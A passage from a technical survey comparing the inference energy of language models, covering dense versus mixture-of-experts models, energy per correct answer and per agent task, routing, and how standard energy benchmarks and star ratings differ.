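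Other pairs give different results. In Caravaca and colleagues' data, the mixture-of-experts model Qwen1.5-MoE-A2.7B used only 36% less energy per response than the dense Qwen1.5-14B, although it has about a fifth as many active parameters. The two models have almost the same total size, and both ran on one H100. DeepSeek-V3, which uses 37 billion of its 671 billion parameters for each token, used 0.69 Wh on 32 A100s, about twice as much as the dense Llama 3.1 405B. The older chips could explain part of that difference, as could software that may not yet have suited DeepSeek-V3's design.

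Mixtral 8x7B, with about 13 billion of its 47 billion parameters active, did better in *TokenPowerBench*, using about as much energy per token as a dense 8B model. Caravaca and colleagues found that Mixtral on two A100s used nearly twice as much energy per token as the dense Llama 2 13B on one. The four-H100 server in *TokenPowerBench* may again explain the difference by making the small dense model look less efficient than it would on a suitably sized machine.

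Two studies of small devices report compatible results for OLMoE, which has 1.3 billion active parameters and 6.9 billion in total. *Does Mixture-of-Experts Actually Help Inference on Consumer and Edge Hardware?* (2026) reports that on a Jetson, a small Nvidia computer, OLMoE used 2.1 times as much energy per token as Llama 3.2 1B, and concludes that energy follows total parameters. *Sustainability Is Not Linear* (2026) is more favourable and places OLMoE's energy per run among dense models of 1 to 2 billion parameters. A dense 2B model uses roughly twice the energy of a dense 1B, so both results are consistent with OLMoE using about as much energy as a dense 2B, which is well above its active size but far below its total.

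### Whether a larger model ever uses less energy per token

None of these measurements shows energy per token falling as a dense model grows with its architecture held fixed. Among very small models it can stay flat, because the chip is waiting rather than computing. In larger models it rises, usually roughly in proportion to the number of parameters. The Pythia result is the closest to an exception, but the larger model in that comparison had a third fewer layers.

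A larger model can use less energy per token than a smaller one if their architectures differ. In the measurements behind the SIMPLE law, all made on one H100, OPT 1.3B achieved 20.7 tokens per joule and the slightly larger Qwen2 1.5B achieved 49.1, so Qwen2 used 58% less energy per token. The main difference is that Qwen2's attention heads share keys and values, which reduces the KV cache. By Pizzini Cavagna and colleagues' formula, the cache accounts for 78% of OPT's energy when prompts and answers are 512 tokens each. Phi-3 Small used less energy per response than the smaller Phi-3 Mini for a similar reason.

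"Scaling up" can therefore mean at least three things. Adding layers or widening them raises energy per token roughly in proportion. Adding experts while keeping the active parameters the same leaves the arithmetic almost unchanged but takes up more memory, which raises energy per token by an amount that depends on the batch and the number of GPUs. Replacing an old model with a larger one of newer design can raise or lower energy per token. A claim that a larger model uses less energy per token should include each model's total and active parameter counts, KV cache size per token and number of GPUs.

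## Whether a larger model can use less energy per completed task

A larger dense model uses more energy per token, so it can use less per correct answer or per completed task only if it writes fewer tokens or fails less often. Measurements show both effects, mostly on tasks that are hard for the smaller model. On easy tasks, the smaller model usually still uses less energy. Figures are for GPU energy unless otherwise stated.

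### How much better the larger model has to be

In an invented example, a small model uses 0.1 J per token and writes 2,000 tokens per attempt, while a large one uses 0.6 J and writes 1,500. An attempt takes 200 J with the small model and 900 J with the large one. Each model retries until it succeeds:

| Tasks | Success rate, small | Success rate, large | Energy per completed task, small | Energy per completed task, large |
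|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard | 10% | 80% | 2,000 J | 1,125 J |
| Easy | 90% | 98% | 222 J | 918 J |

The large model uses 4.5 times as much energy per attempt, so it uses less energy per completed task only if it succeeds more than 4.5 times as often. If it completes 80% of attempts, the small model would have to complete fewer than 17.8%. Since no success rate can exceed 100%, the large model can't use less energy per completed task on any kind of task that the small one completes more than 22% of the time.

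That limit depends heavily on how many tokens the large model generates. With 500 tokens per attempt instead of 1,500, it would use 300 J and could use less energy per completed task than a small model that succeeds up to two-thirds of the time.

### Correct answers within one model family

Alizadeh, Saurabh and Castor (2026), in *Green AI*, ran 25 models on an A100 and had them fill in missing code, which a program then tested. Dividing their energy totals by the number of answers that passed gives energy per correct answer. These are the results for 355 Java tasks in a 16-bit format, after subtracting the GPU's idle power:

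| Model | Energy per token | Energy per response | Passed | Energy per correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Coder 1.3B | 0.73 J | 470 J | 8% | 6,200 J |
| DeepSeek-Coder 6.7B | 2.75 J | 980 J | 65% | 1,500 J |
| Granite-Code 3B | 1.87 J | 270 J | 36% | 760 J |
| Granite-Code 8B | 3.53 J | 560 J | 70% | 810 J |
| Granite-Code 20B | 7.63 J | 1,410 J | 66% | 2,100 J |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 1.5B | 1.04 J | 160 J | 65% | 240 J |
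| Qwen2.5-Coder 7B | 3.12 J | 270 J | 30% | 900 J |

The larger DeepSeek model uses a quarter as much energy per correct answer as the smaller one, which hardly ever passes. With Granite, going from 3B to 8B roughly doubles both the energy per response and the pass rate, so energy per correct answer barely changes. The 20B model then uses far more energy and passes slightly fewer tests. The smallest Qwen model passes 65% of the tasks, which limits how much a higher pass rate can offset the larger model's energy use. The 7B model's low Java score is odd and may reflect the format of its answers more than its ability. In Python it passed 88% against 57% for the 1.5B model, but it still used 21% more energy per correct answer.

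Weak models fail more often on harder questions. In competition mathematics, Yang and Armour found that energy per correct answer ranged from 0.54 to 815 Wh, with the highest figures coming from models that almost never succeeded. Even among the 29 configurations that scored at least 80%, it ranged from 1.5 to 50 Wh. Of these, gpt-oss-120b at medium reasoning effort used the least energy per correct answer, with 5.1 billion of its 117 billion parameters active for each token. GLM-4.7 in thinking mode, which has 32 billion of 355 billion active, used the most.

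Those two models ran on different hardware, so the 33-fold gap isn't due to the models alone. But both have more than 100 billion parameters, so the gap does show that energy per correct answer can vary widely among large models. Across the benchmarks, accuracy and energy per correct answer were only weakly correlated (rank correlation 0.12–0.37).

### Longer tasks favour more reliable models

An agent takes many steps, and one wrong step can spoil the whole task. Siraj and Barbati (2026), in *When Is Smaller Greener?*, work out what this implies for the choice of model. If a model gets each step right with probability ρ and uses r joules per step, it completes a task of L steps with probability ρ^L, so

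energy per completed task = r × L ÷ ρ^L

Two models use the same energy per completed task at the length

L* = ln(r_large ÷ r_small) ÷ ln(ρ_large ÷ ρ_small)

Suppose a small model gets 95% of steps right and a large one 99%, and the small one uses a tenth of the energy per step. On 20-step tasks, the small model succeeds 36% of the time and the large one 82%, but the small model still uses less than a quarter of the energy per completed task. The two use the same energy per completed task at about 56 steps, and the large model uses less on longer tasks.

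They then tested 15 models of 0.6 to 27 billion parameters on a graphics card with 16 GB of memory. In the order task, an agent keeps a running total while a customer adds and removes items. In the tools task, it has to issue the correct command for each change to a customer's five orders, some of which refer back to earlier changes. A run counts as a success only if every step is right. The table gives energy per completed task in kilojoules for two families, and "none" means that no run out of 15 succeeded:

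| Model | Tools, 10 steps | Tools, 20 steps | Tools, 50 steps | Order, 50 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 0.6B | 0.9 | 6.4 | none | none |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 0.2 | 1.5 | none | 2.4 |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.7 | 3.0 | 48.4 | 4.0 |
| Qwen3 14B | 1.8 | 3.6 | 31.7 | 7.0 |
| Ministral 3 3B | 0.3 | 1.8 | none | 3.1 |
| Ministral 3 8B | 0.6 | 1.8 | 12.2 | 6.4 |
| Ministral 3 14B | 1.0 | 3.0 | 21.8 | 5.8 |

The model size that uses the least energy per completed task rises with the length and difficulty of the task. Qwen3 1.7B is the most efficient of its family on short tools tasks but completes none of the 50-step ones. On the easier order task, it is still the most efficient at 50 steps, but at 100 steps it uses 39 kJ per completed task, compared with 10.4 kJ for the 8B model. The 0.6B model is never the most efficient, because it uses about as much energy per step as the 1.7B and makes more mistakes.

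Qwen3.8 27B, the largest of the 15 models, used the least energy on tools tasks longer than about 50 to 60 steps. It never used the least energy on the order task, even at 150 steps. At 20 steps, it used 4.2 kJ per completed order task, while Llama 3.2 3B used 0.39 kJ.

The formula predicted 72 of the 88 observed crossovers within their margin of error, although the team fitted and tested it on the same runs. Some figures come from very few successful runs. The 48.4 kJ for Qwen3 8B, for example, seems to come from only one.

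The design also favours reliable models. An agent gets no credit for correcting an earlier mistake, and a failed attempt runs to the end, so it uses as much energy as a successful one. Stopping each attempt at its first error would help the weaker models most and move the crossovers to longer tasks. But the team turned off random variation in the output, so a second attempt at the same task would probably repeat the mistake. The energy per completed task is an average over 15 different tasks, and it doesn't show that a small model could finish the ones it failed.

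Weak models have also used most of their energy on failures in less artificial tasks. In one set of measurements from *Energy per Successful Goal*, made on a GB10, agents built on TinyLlama used 77% of their energy on goals they got wrong, compared with 12% for Mistral and none for Qwen3. *SWEnergy* (2025) tested small models in agents that repair software. One combination, the agent AutoCodeRover with a Gemma model, used 216 kJ on average (processor and GPU, above idle). It resolved no issues in any repetition, so no energy saving per token could make up for its failures.

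### Whether larger models write fewer tokens

*OckBench* found that, on 200 reasoning problems, the 9B Qwen3.5 model got 21.5% right and wrote about 115,000 tokens per answer, while Qwen3.5-397B-A17B got 67.5% right with about 26,000. That is roughly 536,000 tokens per correct answer for the smaller model and 39,000 for the larger one, so the larger model uses less energy per correct answer unless each of its tokens takes about 14 times as much energy. It has 17 billion active parameters, so the ratio is probably well below 14 on a suitable server.

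The margin is less certain when the model doesn't fit in the GPU's memory. Yang and Armour ran this model and a 122B model on a single GH200, keeping most of their parameters in the host's memory. Energy per token was 1.8 to 7.2 times what they would have expected from the number of active parameters.

*OckBench* also exaggerates the difference, because it uses the problems on which the length of models' answers varied most. The 9B model can write less, too. With thinking mode off, it came within five points of the best average score in its hardware class in Yang and Armour's tests.

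On easy requests, larger models often write more. In one example from *Do LLMs Overthink Basic Math Reasoning?* (2025), Llama 70B and 8B both compute a factorial correctly, but the 70B uses far more tokens. In an arithmetic example, GPT-4o used 8.7 times as many tokens as GPT-4o mini for the same correct answer. *Small Talk, Big Impact* (2026), which studies chatbot replies to users who say thank you, also found that larger models tend to write longer replies. In the eight game-like tasks of *Unveiling the Learning Mind of Language Models* (2025), response length depended more on model family than on model size.

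*The Energy Cost of Reasoning* (Jin, Wei and Brooks, 2025) offers a way to reconcile these findings. It compared reasoning models of four sizes and found that correct answers had similar lengths at every size. Wrong answers were longer, but less so for larger models. If this holds generally, a larger model saves tokens mostly on questions the smaller model would get wrong, so the saving should appear on hard questions but not on easy ones.

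Short answers don't guarantee low energy use either. In Yang and Armour's data, Qwen3-235B-A22B-Instruct scores well for the number of tokens it uses, but each token takes about 3 J, and the model isn't on the energy frontier.

### A small model with extra reasoning

A user can let a small model reason for longer instead of switching to a larger one. Jin and colleagues compared the two options using Qwen2.5 models of 1.5, 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters, on A100s with a batch size of 16. Each size came in a plain version and a reasoning version trained on the output of DeepSeek-R1. On 500 mathematics problems, the 1.5B reasoning model got 83.2% right and used 135 Wh, while the plain 32B model got 45.7% right and used 425 Wh. The larger model used 5.7 times as much energy per correct answer.

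This comparison reflects differences in training more than differences in size. The paper describes the plain models as lacking further training, so a 32B model tuned to follow requests would probably score much higher. The plain models' answers were mostly around 200 tokens long, but some wrong answers were much longer and may account for a large part of the 425 Wh.

The smaller models also do well when the reasoning models are compared only with each other, which is a fairer comparison. The 7B model scored 89.6% on the mathematics problems, just below the best score at any size, 89.8%. On a harder coding benchmark, the 32B model scored 7.8 points higher than the 14B but used 1.74 times as much energy, or about 1.6 times as much per correct answer.

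The clearest evidence here in favour of the larger model is their comparison of the plain 1.5B and 7B models on the coding benchmarks. The 7B model was 16.8 points more accurate and used 40% less energy per response, even before counting failures. This is presumably because the 1.5B model more often failed to stop.

Wilhelm, Wittkopp and Kao (2025), in *Beyond Test-Time Compute Strategies*, reached the opposite conclusion about extra reasoning. They tested Llama models on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, sending one request at a time to an L40S GPU. The 1B model answered directly, took a majority vote over up to 16 answers, or reasoned step by step for up to 512 tokens. The 8B model only answered directly. For the computer science questions, relative to the plain 1B model:

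| | Accuracy | Energy | Energy per correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1B, direct answer | 38% | 1 | 1 |
| 1B, majority vote | 39% | 2.2 | 2.1 |
| 1B, step by step | 43% | 140 | 123 |
| 8B, direct answer | 56% | 1.42 | 0.96 |

The 8B model answers 50% more questions correctly than the 1B model, for about the same energy per correct answer. In economics, it used 6% more energy per correct answer. These ratios make the 1B model look more efficient than it is, because guessing among four options would get 25% of the questions right.

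The factor of 140 is largely due to the test's format: a direct answer was a single letter, so almost any reasoning would multiply the energy many times over. The 1B model also reasoned only because it was prompted to. Jin and colleagues instead tested models trained to reason, and found that reasoning multiplied energy by an average of 3.7 on mathematics and 10.4 on coding.

The two studies agree about questions that mostly test knowledge. On Jin and colleagues' common-sense benchmarks, the plain 1.5B model scored higher than the reasoning versions of both the 1.5B and 7B models. Reasoning can help a small model work something out, but it doesn't supply facts the model never learned, so a larger model is the better use of energy when a question depends on those facts.

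Reasoning uses a lot of energy per correct answer, even where it improves accuracy. On most of Yang and Armour's benchmarks, the median energy per correct answer was 1.7 to 4.5 times as high for configurations with thinking on as for those without it. *Rethinking Model Efficiency* (2026) reports that large models with short outputs are more accurate and faster than small models with long reasoning, though it measured time rather than energy.

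Long reasoning also shrinks the small model's energy advantage per token, because KV cache size differs less between small and large models than parameter count does. *Kinetics* (2025) points out that earlier studies of extra reasoning largely overlooked memory access.

### Small specialised models

A small model trained for one kind of work may beat a large general one on both energy and quality. The best-known early evidence is *Power Hungry Processing*, a 2023 study of 88 models by Luccioni, Jernite and Strubell. According to Siraj and Barbati's summary, general-purpose generative models used much more energy than task-specific ones. The size of that gap is out of date because the general models of that time were much weaker than current ones. But a model that only sorts messages into categories still avoids the decode phase that every chat model needs.

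Among models that do write text, the Java results of Alizadeh and colleagues give a more current comparison. The last column is again calculated from their totals:

| Model | Type | Passed | Energy per correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| CodeGemma 7B | coding | 67% | 900 J |
| Gemma 7B | general | 47% | 2,500 J |
| DeepSeek-Coder 6.7B | coding | 65% | 1,500 J |
| DeepSeek LLM 7B | general | 33% | 1,700 J |
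| Qwen2.5-Coder 1.5B | coding | 65% | 240 J |
| Llama 3 8B | general | 58% | 780 J |
| Qwen3 4B | general | 68% | 420 J |
| DeepSeek-Coder-V2 16B | coding, mixture of experts | 89% | 370 J |

CodeGemma and Gemma use almost the same energy per token, but CodeGemma uses less per completed task because it writes about half as much and passes more tests. The two DeepSeek models are much closer in energy use because the general model writes shorter answers, although it passes only half as many tests as the coding model. Qwen2.5-Coder 1.5B uses less energy and passes more tests than the general Llama 3 8B, with less than a fifth of the parameters.

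The advantage of specialised coding models can shrink quickly. The general Qwen3 4B passes slightly more tests than most of them and uses less than half as much energy per correct answer as CodeGemma. The mixture-of-experts model has the highest score and, according to the paper, activates only about 4 billion of its 16 billion parameters.

These figures exclude the energy used to train a specialised model. If the extra training took 100 kWh and the model then saved 540 J per correct answer, the difference between Qwen2.5-Coder and Llama 3 here, the savings would offset the training energy after about 670,000 correct answers.

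### Retries need a reliable check

Without a way to check the answer, nobody knows when to retry. In the invented example, a user with a hard task would get a wrong answer from the small model nine times out of ten.

An imperfect check helps the small model less than it helps the large one. Suppose the check lets through a tenth of wrong answers. On the hard tasks, 47% of the small model's passing answers would then be wrong, compared with 2% of the large model's.

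Checking also uses energy, and a model that fails more often needs more checks. If each check takes 100 J, a hard task takes 3,000 J with the small model and 1,250 J with the large one. If each check takes 10 kJ, as some of Abkin and colleagues' bug-fix tests did, the small model would need to succeed at least 94% as often as the large one to use no more energy per completed task.

Majority voting does not require a separate check of the answers, but it works only for a model that is usually right. Jin and colleagues note that voting over five answers can lower accuracy when the model's success rate is below one half.

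Some tasks, such as sending a payment, don't allow a second attempt. Siraj and Barbati calculated how long a task each model could complete on the first try 90% of the time. For the order task, the limit was about 9 steps for Llama 3.2 3B, 52 for Qwen3 8B and 230 for Qwen3.8 27B. For the tools task, no model's limit was above about 9 steps, so they suggest asking a person to confirm each irreversible action. In these cases the required reliability rules out the small models, however little energy they use.

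### Sending only hard requests to the large model

An operator doesn't have to choose one model for everything. A router estimates how hard each request is and picks a model before either has started. A cascade tries the small model first and calls the large one only if the answer fails a check. With the two invented models, and equal numbers of easy and hard tasks, the average energy per completed task is:

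| Method | Easy | Hard | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small model only | 222 J | 2,000 J | 1,111 J |
| Large model only | 918 J | 1,125 J | 1,022 J |
| Cascade | 291 J | 1,232 J | 761 J |
| Router that never errs | 222 J | 1,125 J | 674 J |

The cascade figures assume that the check is perfect and uses no energy, and that the large model does equally well on tasks the small one has failed. The cascade uses a little more energy on hard tasks, where the small model's attempt is usually wasted, but saves much more on easy ones. A router that misjudged a tenth of the easy requests and a tenth of the hard ones would average 752 J, only slightly less than the cascade.

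Most of the evidence for routing concerns monetary cost. Siraj and Barbati describe a 2026 study by Nowak in which a router sent each of 500 business prompts to either a cheaper or a stronger model. The routed system answered 94.4% of them sufficiently, compared with 94.6% for the stronger model alone, and cost 37.4% less. Wilhelm and colleagues propose a router that predicts both accuracy and energy for each request.

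Routing adds overhead, since an extra H100 for the small model uses 2,880 Wh a day even when idle. If routing saves 348 J per task compared with using the large model alone, the operator needs about 30,000 tasks a day to offset that idle energy. Splitting the traffic also leaves each model with smaller batches, which raises energy per token on a server that isn't saturated.

A router also has to detect requests that neither model can handle. In *AgentStop*'s web-search tasks, a failed attempt used 0.35 Wh with Qwen3-30B-A3B and 0.10 Wh with Qwen3-1.7B. Sending every difficult request to the larger model therefore wastes more energy if it also fails on many of them.

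## Comparing models from different families with standard tests

People choosing a model usually compare candidates from several developers rather than two sizes from one family, and those candidates differ in many ways at once. Public tests hold some of these differences fixed, but they don't all fix the same ones, and one test's figure is 43 times another's for nearly the same model. Figures in this section are GPU energy per response unless otherwise noted.

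### Obstacles to a fair comparison

Model families split text into tokens differently, so a rule defined in tokens doesn't treat them equally. If one tokenizer produces 20% more tokens than another for the same text, a cap of 32,000 output tokens limits the model using it to the amount of text the other model could write in about 26,700 tokens.

Models also differ in how much they write by default. Chung and colleagues found that, for the same prompts, Mistral Large's chat answers were on average 36% longer than those of Mixtral 8x7B, a model from the same developer.

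Reasoning settings can matter more than the choice of model. OpenAI's gpt-oss models reason at low, medium or high effort, and the December 2025 leaderboard of AI Energy Score gives all three for its reasoning test:

| Energy per response | Low | Medium | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b | 1.14 Wh | 4.12 Wh | 5.51 Wh |
| gpt-oss-120b | 5.31 Wh | 6.59 Wh | 8.50 Wh |
| Ratio | 4.7 | 1.6 | 1.5 |

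The smaller model at high effort uses slightly more energy than the larger one at low effort. When a table omits the effort setting, readers have to guess it. For example, the same leaderboard lists Qwen3-30B-A3B at 11.1 Wh and Qwen3-235B-A22B at 0.30 Wh. The two runs probably used different reasoning modes, because a model with seven times as many active parameters is unlikely to use 1/37 of the energy for the same kind of answer.

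Differences in architecture make it hard to match models by size. Google's Gemma-4-E2B, for example, has about 5 billion parameters, but Google counts only 2 billion as "effective", so it could be compared as a 2B or a 5B model. Models of equal size can also need very different amounts of memory for their KV caches, as the Phi-3 models did.

Number formats raise a similar problem. OpenAI stores most of each gpt-oss model in a 4-bit format, while Google publishes its Gemma models in BF16, a 16-bit format. Testing both in 16 bits would mean converting gpt-oss into a form that few people would run. Yang and Armour accept the formats that developers publish and treat each one as a separate configuration. But chips don't support all formats equally. NVFP4 models run natively on the RTX 5090, while on the H100 the software keeps the parameters in 4 bits and does the arithmetic in 16.

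Software support is the hardest difference to see from outside. In AI Energy Score's text-generation test, IBM's granite-4.0-h-tiny used 82 Wh per 1,000 queries, five times as much as granite-4.0-micro, even though it uses fewer parameters per token. The "h" models replace most of their attention layers with a different kind of layer, and the test's general-purpose library may have run those layers with slow code. If so, the high figure is due more to the library than to the model, and faster code could lower it sharply.

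### What four standard tests hold fixed

| | AI Energy Score | ML.ENERGY Benchmark | MLPerf Power | TokenPowerBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main use | Rating models | Measuring models as a busy service runs them | Comparing machines | Profiling one's own set-up |
| Load | One request at a time | Full batch, at several batch sizes | Set by the test's rules | Chosen by the user |
| Energy counted | GPU | GPU | Whole system | GPU, processor, memory and, with suitable sensors, the whole server |
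| Answers checked | No | No | Yes, against a threshold | No |
| Main result | Wh per 1,000 queries, and stars | J per response | Energy efficiency of a system | J per token, split by phase |

AI Energy Score gives each text-generation model 1,000 prompts, taken equally from encyclopedia articles, web pages and conversations, and repeats the test ten times on H100s. It also measures the energy used by the processor and memory, but leaves this out of the score because these parts vary between computers. It uses a batch size of 1 so that no model gains from being tested in larger batches than another. Anyone can submit an open model through a web page, and a company can test a closed model in a sealed software container on its own machine and upload only the logs.

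Chung and colleagues object that this design is unrealistic because real services don't process one request at a time. The ranking may not hold for a busy server, because batching can help some models more than others. In Yang and Armour's runs, the energy penalty for serving one request at a time ranged from 2.9 to 18.5 times, so two models whose energy differs by a factor of up to about 6 could change places.

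The ML.ENERGY Benchmark keeps the batch full. It counts only the energy used by GPUs, because they account for 50–70% of the power that data centres provide for such work, and because the same GPU model is used in many different servers, so other people can reuse the results. Chung and colleagues advise against the common shortcut of using the chip's rated maximum power instead of measuring. In the worst case they found, CodeGemma 2B on an H100, this overstated the energy by a factor of 4.1.

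The benchmark has changed since that paper. Version 3.0, released on 4 February 2026, added the gpt-oss, Qwen3 and DeepSeek R1 models, problem solving with reasoning, and B200 GPUs, according to the ML.ENERGY Newsletter's *Release* (2026). The ML.ENERGY Newsletter also lists a toolkit the team released a month later that lets programs read the data, and an article the team published on how hard it is to measure short jobs or back-to-back runs.

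MLPerf Power is part of MLPerf, a set of industry tests in which hardware makers run the same models on their own systems. Reporting energy is optional. Makers could gain speed or save energy by giving worse answers, so the tests need rules to prevent this. NVIDIA lists the conditions for Llama 2 70B in the speed test. A submission must reach 99.9% of the model's score with 32-bit numbers, and its answers must average more than 90% of the reference length of 294 tokens. These conditions limit how much a company can reduce numerical precision or shorten answers.

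Such thresholds would help compare model families, but MLPerf Power covers few models. Chung and colleagues count at most a handful of architectures per task, and sometimes only one. Submitters also need physical access to the machine to attach a power analyser, which rules out most people who rent servers. The result does, however, include the energy used by fans, processors and power supplies, which GPU-only tests miss.

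*TokenPowerBench* was a response to those two limits. It reads the sensors already in the server, works with four serving engines and accepts users' own prompts, so that operators can measure the set-up they actually run. It labels each power reading as prefill or decode and adds up the energy for each phase. This helps explain why one model family does well on long documents and another on long answers.

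The split between prefill and decode energy is less reliable on a busy server. Many engines process part of one user's prompt in the same step as other users' output tokens, so a single power reading can cover both phases. A short prefill can also end before the GPU's sensor updates. The split is most reliable for long prompts in tests that run the two phases separately.

### How to read a star rating

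Hugging Face's *Announcing AI Energy Score Ratings* compares the scheme's one to five stars with the energy labels on household appliances. The stars are simple and a buyer can write them into a contract, but they are also easy to misread.

Star ratings compare text-generation models only within one of three classes, which are based on the hardware the models need. Llama 3 70B has five stars at 1,720 Wh per 1,000 queries, while Microsoft's phi-4, which is in the class for small models, has one star at 29 Wh. The classes make sense for someone who has already chosen a model size, but the stars can't show whether a larger model is more efficient than a smaller one.

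The AI Energy Score documentation describes the stars both as equal slices of the energy range and as fifths of the list of models. The published ratings fit equal slices, which makes them sensitive to a single extreme result. In the small class, granite-4.0-h-tiny's 82 Wh stretched the range so far that all eleven other models tested in December 2025 received four or five stars.

The documentation also says that older models will be rated again at each update. But in the December 2025 edition, the stars match slices calculated separately for the models tested in February and those tested in December. Llama 3.1 8B, tested in February, has three stars at 17.4 Wh, while Phi-4-reasoning-plus, tested in December, has five at 18.4 Wh. Phi-4-reasoning-plus gets only two stars in the reasoning test, where it uses about 500 times as much energy per query. The watt-hours for the relevant task are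 a better guide than the stars.

### Llama 70B on two tests

*Energy use of AI inference, efficiency pathways, and test-time scaling* compares two measurements of Llama 3.1 70B's energy use. AI Energy Score reports 1.72 Wh per response. Version 3.0 of the ML.ENERGY Benchmark reports 0.04 Wh per response on four H100s, with responses averaging 361 tokens.

The AI Energy Score leaderboard has no entry for Llama 3.1 70B, and its 1.72 Wh figure is for the previous release, Llama 3 70B. Both releases have the same number of parameters and layers, so they should use nearly the same energy per token. But the leaderboard lists the version without instruction tuning, which may write longer responses.

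Both tests measured only GPU energy and ran the model in a 16-bit format, so neither the measurement boundary nor the number format explains the gap. The remaining possible causes are the load, the software and the length of the answers. Serving one request at a time raised energy per token by at most 18.5 times in Yang and Armour's runs, so load alone probably doesn't explain the gap.

The 1.72 Wh figure also looks high for a test of this kind. On the same leaderboard, Llama 3 8B used 0.017 Wh, so the 70B model used 99 times as much energy with 8.8 times as many parameters. For single requests, an energy ratio of about 9 would be normal. A likely cause is that the 70B model ran on several GPUs. General-purpose libraries often put different layers on different GPUs, which take turns and draw power while they wait. Apertus 70B, a model of the same size, used 0.70 Wh. The factor of 43 is therefore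 probably an extreme case rather than the usual difference between the two tests.

Elsworth and colleagues compared the same two tests in 2025 and found only a sixfold gap, with about 580 and 3,600 prompts per kilowatt-hour, or 1.72 and 0.28 Wh per prompt. The 1.72 Wh figure is the same in both comparisons, so the whole difference comes from the ML.ENERGY figure, which fell from 0.28 to 0.04 Wh. They wrote before version 3.0 came out and presumably used an earlier release, with older software and perhaps other settings. Anyone who quotes a result from one of these benchmarks should therefore give its version.

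Both tests are right about what they measure. A researcher who sends prompts one by one to a model on a private server will see energy use closer to the AI Energy Score result, while the ML.ENERGY figure is much closer for a chat service with thousands of users.

### Official standards and legal duties

As of December 2026, no government or standards body seems to have set an official test for inference energy. The international standards organisation ISO published a technical report on the environmental sustainability of AI systems in 2025, but ISO technical reports do not set requirements.

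The closest legal duty is in the European Union's AI Act. Developers of general-purpose models have to document each model's energy consumption, which they may estimate from the computing resources used if they don't know it. They must give this documentation to regulators on request but don't have to publish it. Developers of open-source models are exempt unless the model is powerful enough to count as a systemic risk. The law doesn't prescribe a workload, a batch size or a measurement boundary, so two companies could both comply with figures that can't be compared. The voluntary code of practice for these developers calls for the amount of computation used in inference instead of the energy, on the grounds that the energy depends on more than the model.

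Separate EU rules require large data centres to report their energy use every year. Those totals cover whole buildings and can't be divided among models.

The French government runs a public ranking of models in which users vote for the better of two answers. compar:IA's *From votes to a leaderboard*, updated in June 2026, lists each model's average energy per 1,000 tokens beside its satisfaction score. This lets ordinary users compare models' energy use, but a per-token figure does not account for differences in answer length.

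Where suppliers have no legal duty to disclose energy use, buyers have to ask for it. AI Energy Score offers sample wording for tenders and contracts that requires a supplier to provide a score or, if it has none, its estimated energy use for typical workloads. A buyer who receives an estimate should also ask what load and answer length it is based on, because these can change the figure more than the choice of supplier does.

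### How much energy equally capable models use

Yang and Armour tested many model families under a full load and scored their answers. None of the four tests combines all three. For their main comparison, they divided 82 configurations into three groups by memory requirement and ran each group on one machine: an RTX 5090, an RTX PRO 6000 or a server with eight H100s. The first two groups used BF16 and the third used FP8.

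Each configuration's score is the plain average of its seven benchmark scores. Its energy figure is the geometric mean, the seventh root of the product of the seven energies per attempt. In a sum, coding would typically make up 25–29% of the total and following instructions only 3–5%, so a model could look efficient just by being brief at coding. With the geometric mean, halving the energy of one benchmark has the same effect whichever benchmark it is. The sum and the geometric mean ranked the configurations almost identically (rank correlation of at least 0.985).

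Only 21 of the 82 configurations were on a Pareto frontier. For each of the other 61, the team found the lowest-energy configuration that scored at least as well. The median configuration off the frontier used 2.6 to 4.8 times as much energy as that alternative, depending on the group.

The largest difference was on the RTX PRO 6000:

| | Granite-4.2-30b | Gemma-4-26B-A4B |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | IBM | Google |
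| Total parameters | 30 billion | 26 billion |
| Active parameters | 30 billion | 4 billion |
| Thinking mode | on | off |
| Average score | 77.6 | 79.5 |
| Energy | 1,307 Wh | 49 Wh |

The two models are close in total size and score, but Granite used 27 times as much energy. It is dense, so it uses about seven times as many parameters for each token, and it wrote out its reasoning. The gap is therefore partly due to a setting, and someone who already runs Granite could save energy by turning thinking off, though the score might be lower.

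The same caution applies to the medians. For some configurations, the better alternative may be the same model with thinking off, since eight of the 44 models tested in both modes scored lower with thinking on. An alternative with a higher average score can also be worse at the one skill a user needs, such as calling tools. A typical user of these configurations could look for a saving of 2.6 to 4.8 times, but only a test on the user's own tasks can confirm it.

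Energy per correct answer still varies widely within a single benchmark. In competition mathematics, the team grouped configurations by accuracy into bands of five percentage points, from 40% to 90% correct. Within every band, the configuration that used the most energy per correct answer used 12 to 36 times as much as the one that used the least, although some of that difference comes from the different machines.

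The frontier includes models from at least four families (Qwen, Gemma, Mistral and GLM). It is fairly stable when the data change. The team recalculated it 2,000 times with random variation in scores and energies, and 18 of the 21 members stayed on it at least 85% of the time. The other three were near ties with their neighbours. Dropping any one benchmark left 16 of the 21 in place. The output caps create more uncertainty. If cut-off answers would have been right as often as finished ones, several thinking configurations would join the top of each frontier, but every member with thinking off would keep its place.

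### Why token and parameter counts are poor substitutes

Many comparisons use token counts because anyone can read them from a log, but a token count can substitute for energy only if energy per token is similar across models. Yang and Armour found that energy per token varied by a factor of 3 to 10 within each group, even after excluding the highest and lowest tenths.

The number of tokens a model wrote was almost unrelated to the energy it used per token (correlation −0.23 to +0.02). A wordy model can therefore use less energy than a brief one if its energy per token is low enough, which is why ranking models by token count put 18–24% of pairs in the wrong order.

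Token counts do better than that when one model thinks and the other doesn't, because their outputs differ so much in length. Token counts explain 60–85% of the variation in energy (on a logarithmic scale) across all configurations, but much of this comes from the gap between thinking and non-thinking modes. Among configurations in the same mode, energy per token matters about as much as length.

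In the earlier comparison of two Gemma models that wrote equally long answers, Gemma-3-12B used 23 times as much energy as Gemma-4-E2B, both without thinking on an RTX 5090. The 12B model has only six times as many effective parameters, so something else must have added to the difference. Memory is a likely cause, because in BF16 the 12B model fills about 24 of the card's 32 gigabytes, which leaves little room for KV caches and forces small batches. The E2B model takes up about 10 gigabytes.

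Such errors change which models look worth using. The team also drew the frontier using token counts instead of energy, this time including all number formats. This token-based frontier included only 10 of the 25 configurations on the energy frontier. It left out Gemma-4-26B-A4B, the efficient model in the comparison with Granite, because that model writes many tokens but uses little energy on each.

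Active parameters predict total energy even less well. Their rank correlation with it was 0.28–0.52, against 0.70–0.79 for tokens. A standard formula for bell-shaped data converts a rank correlation ρ into the share of pairs in the wrong order:
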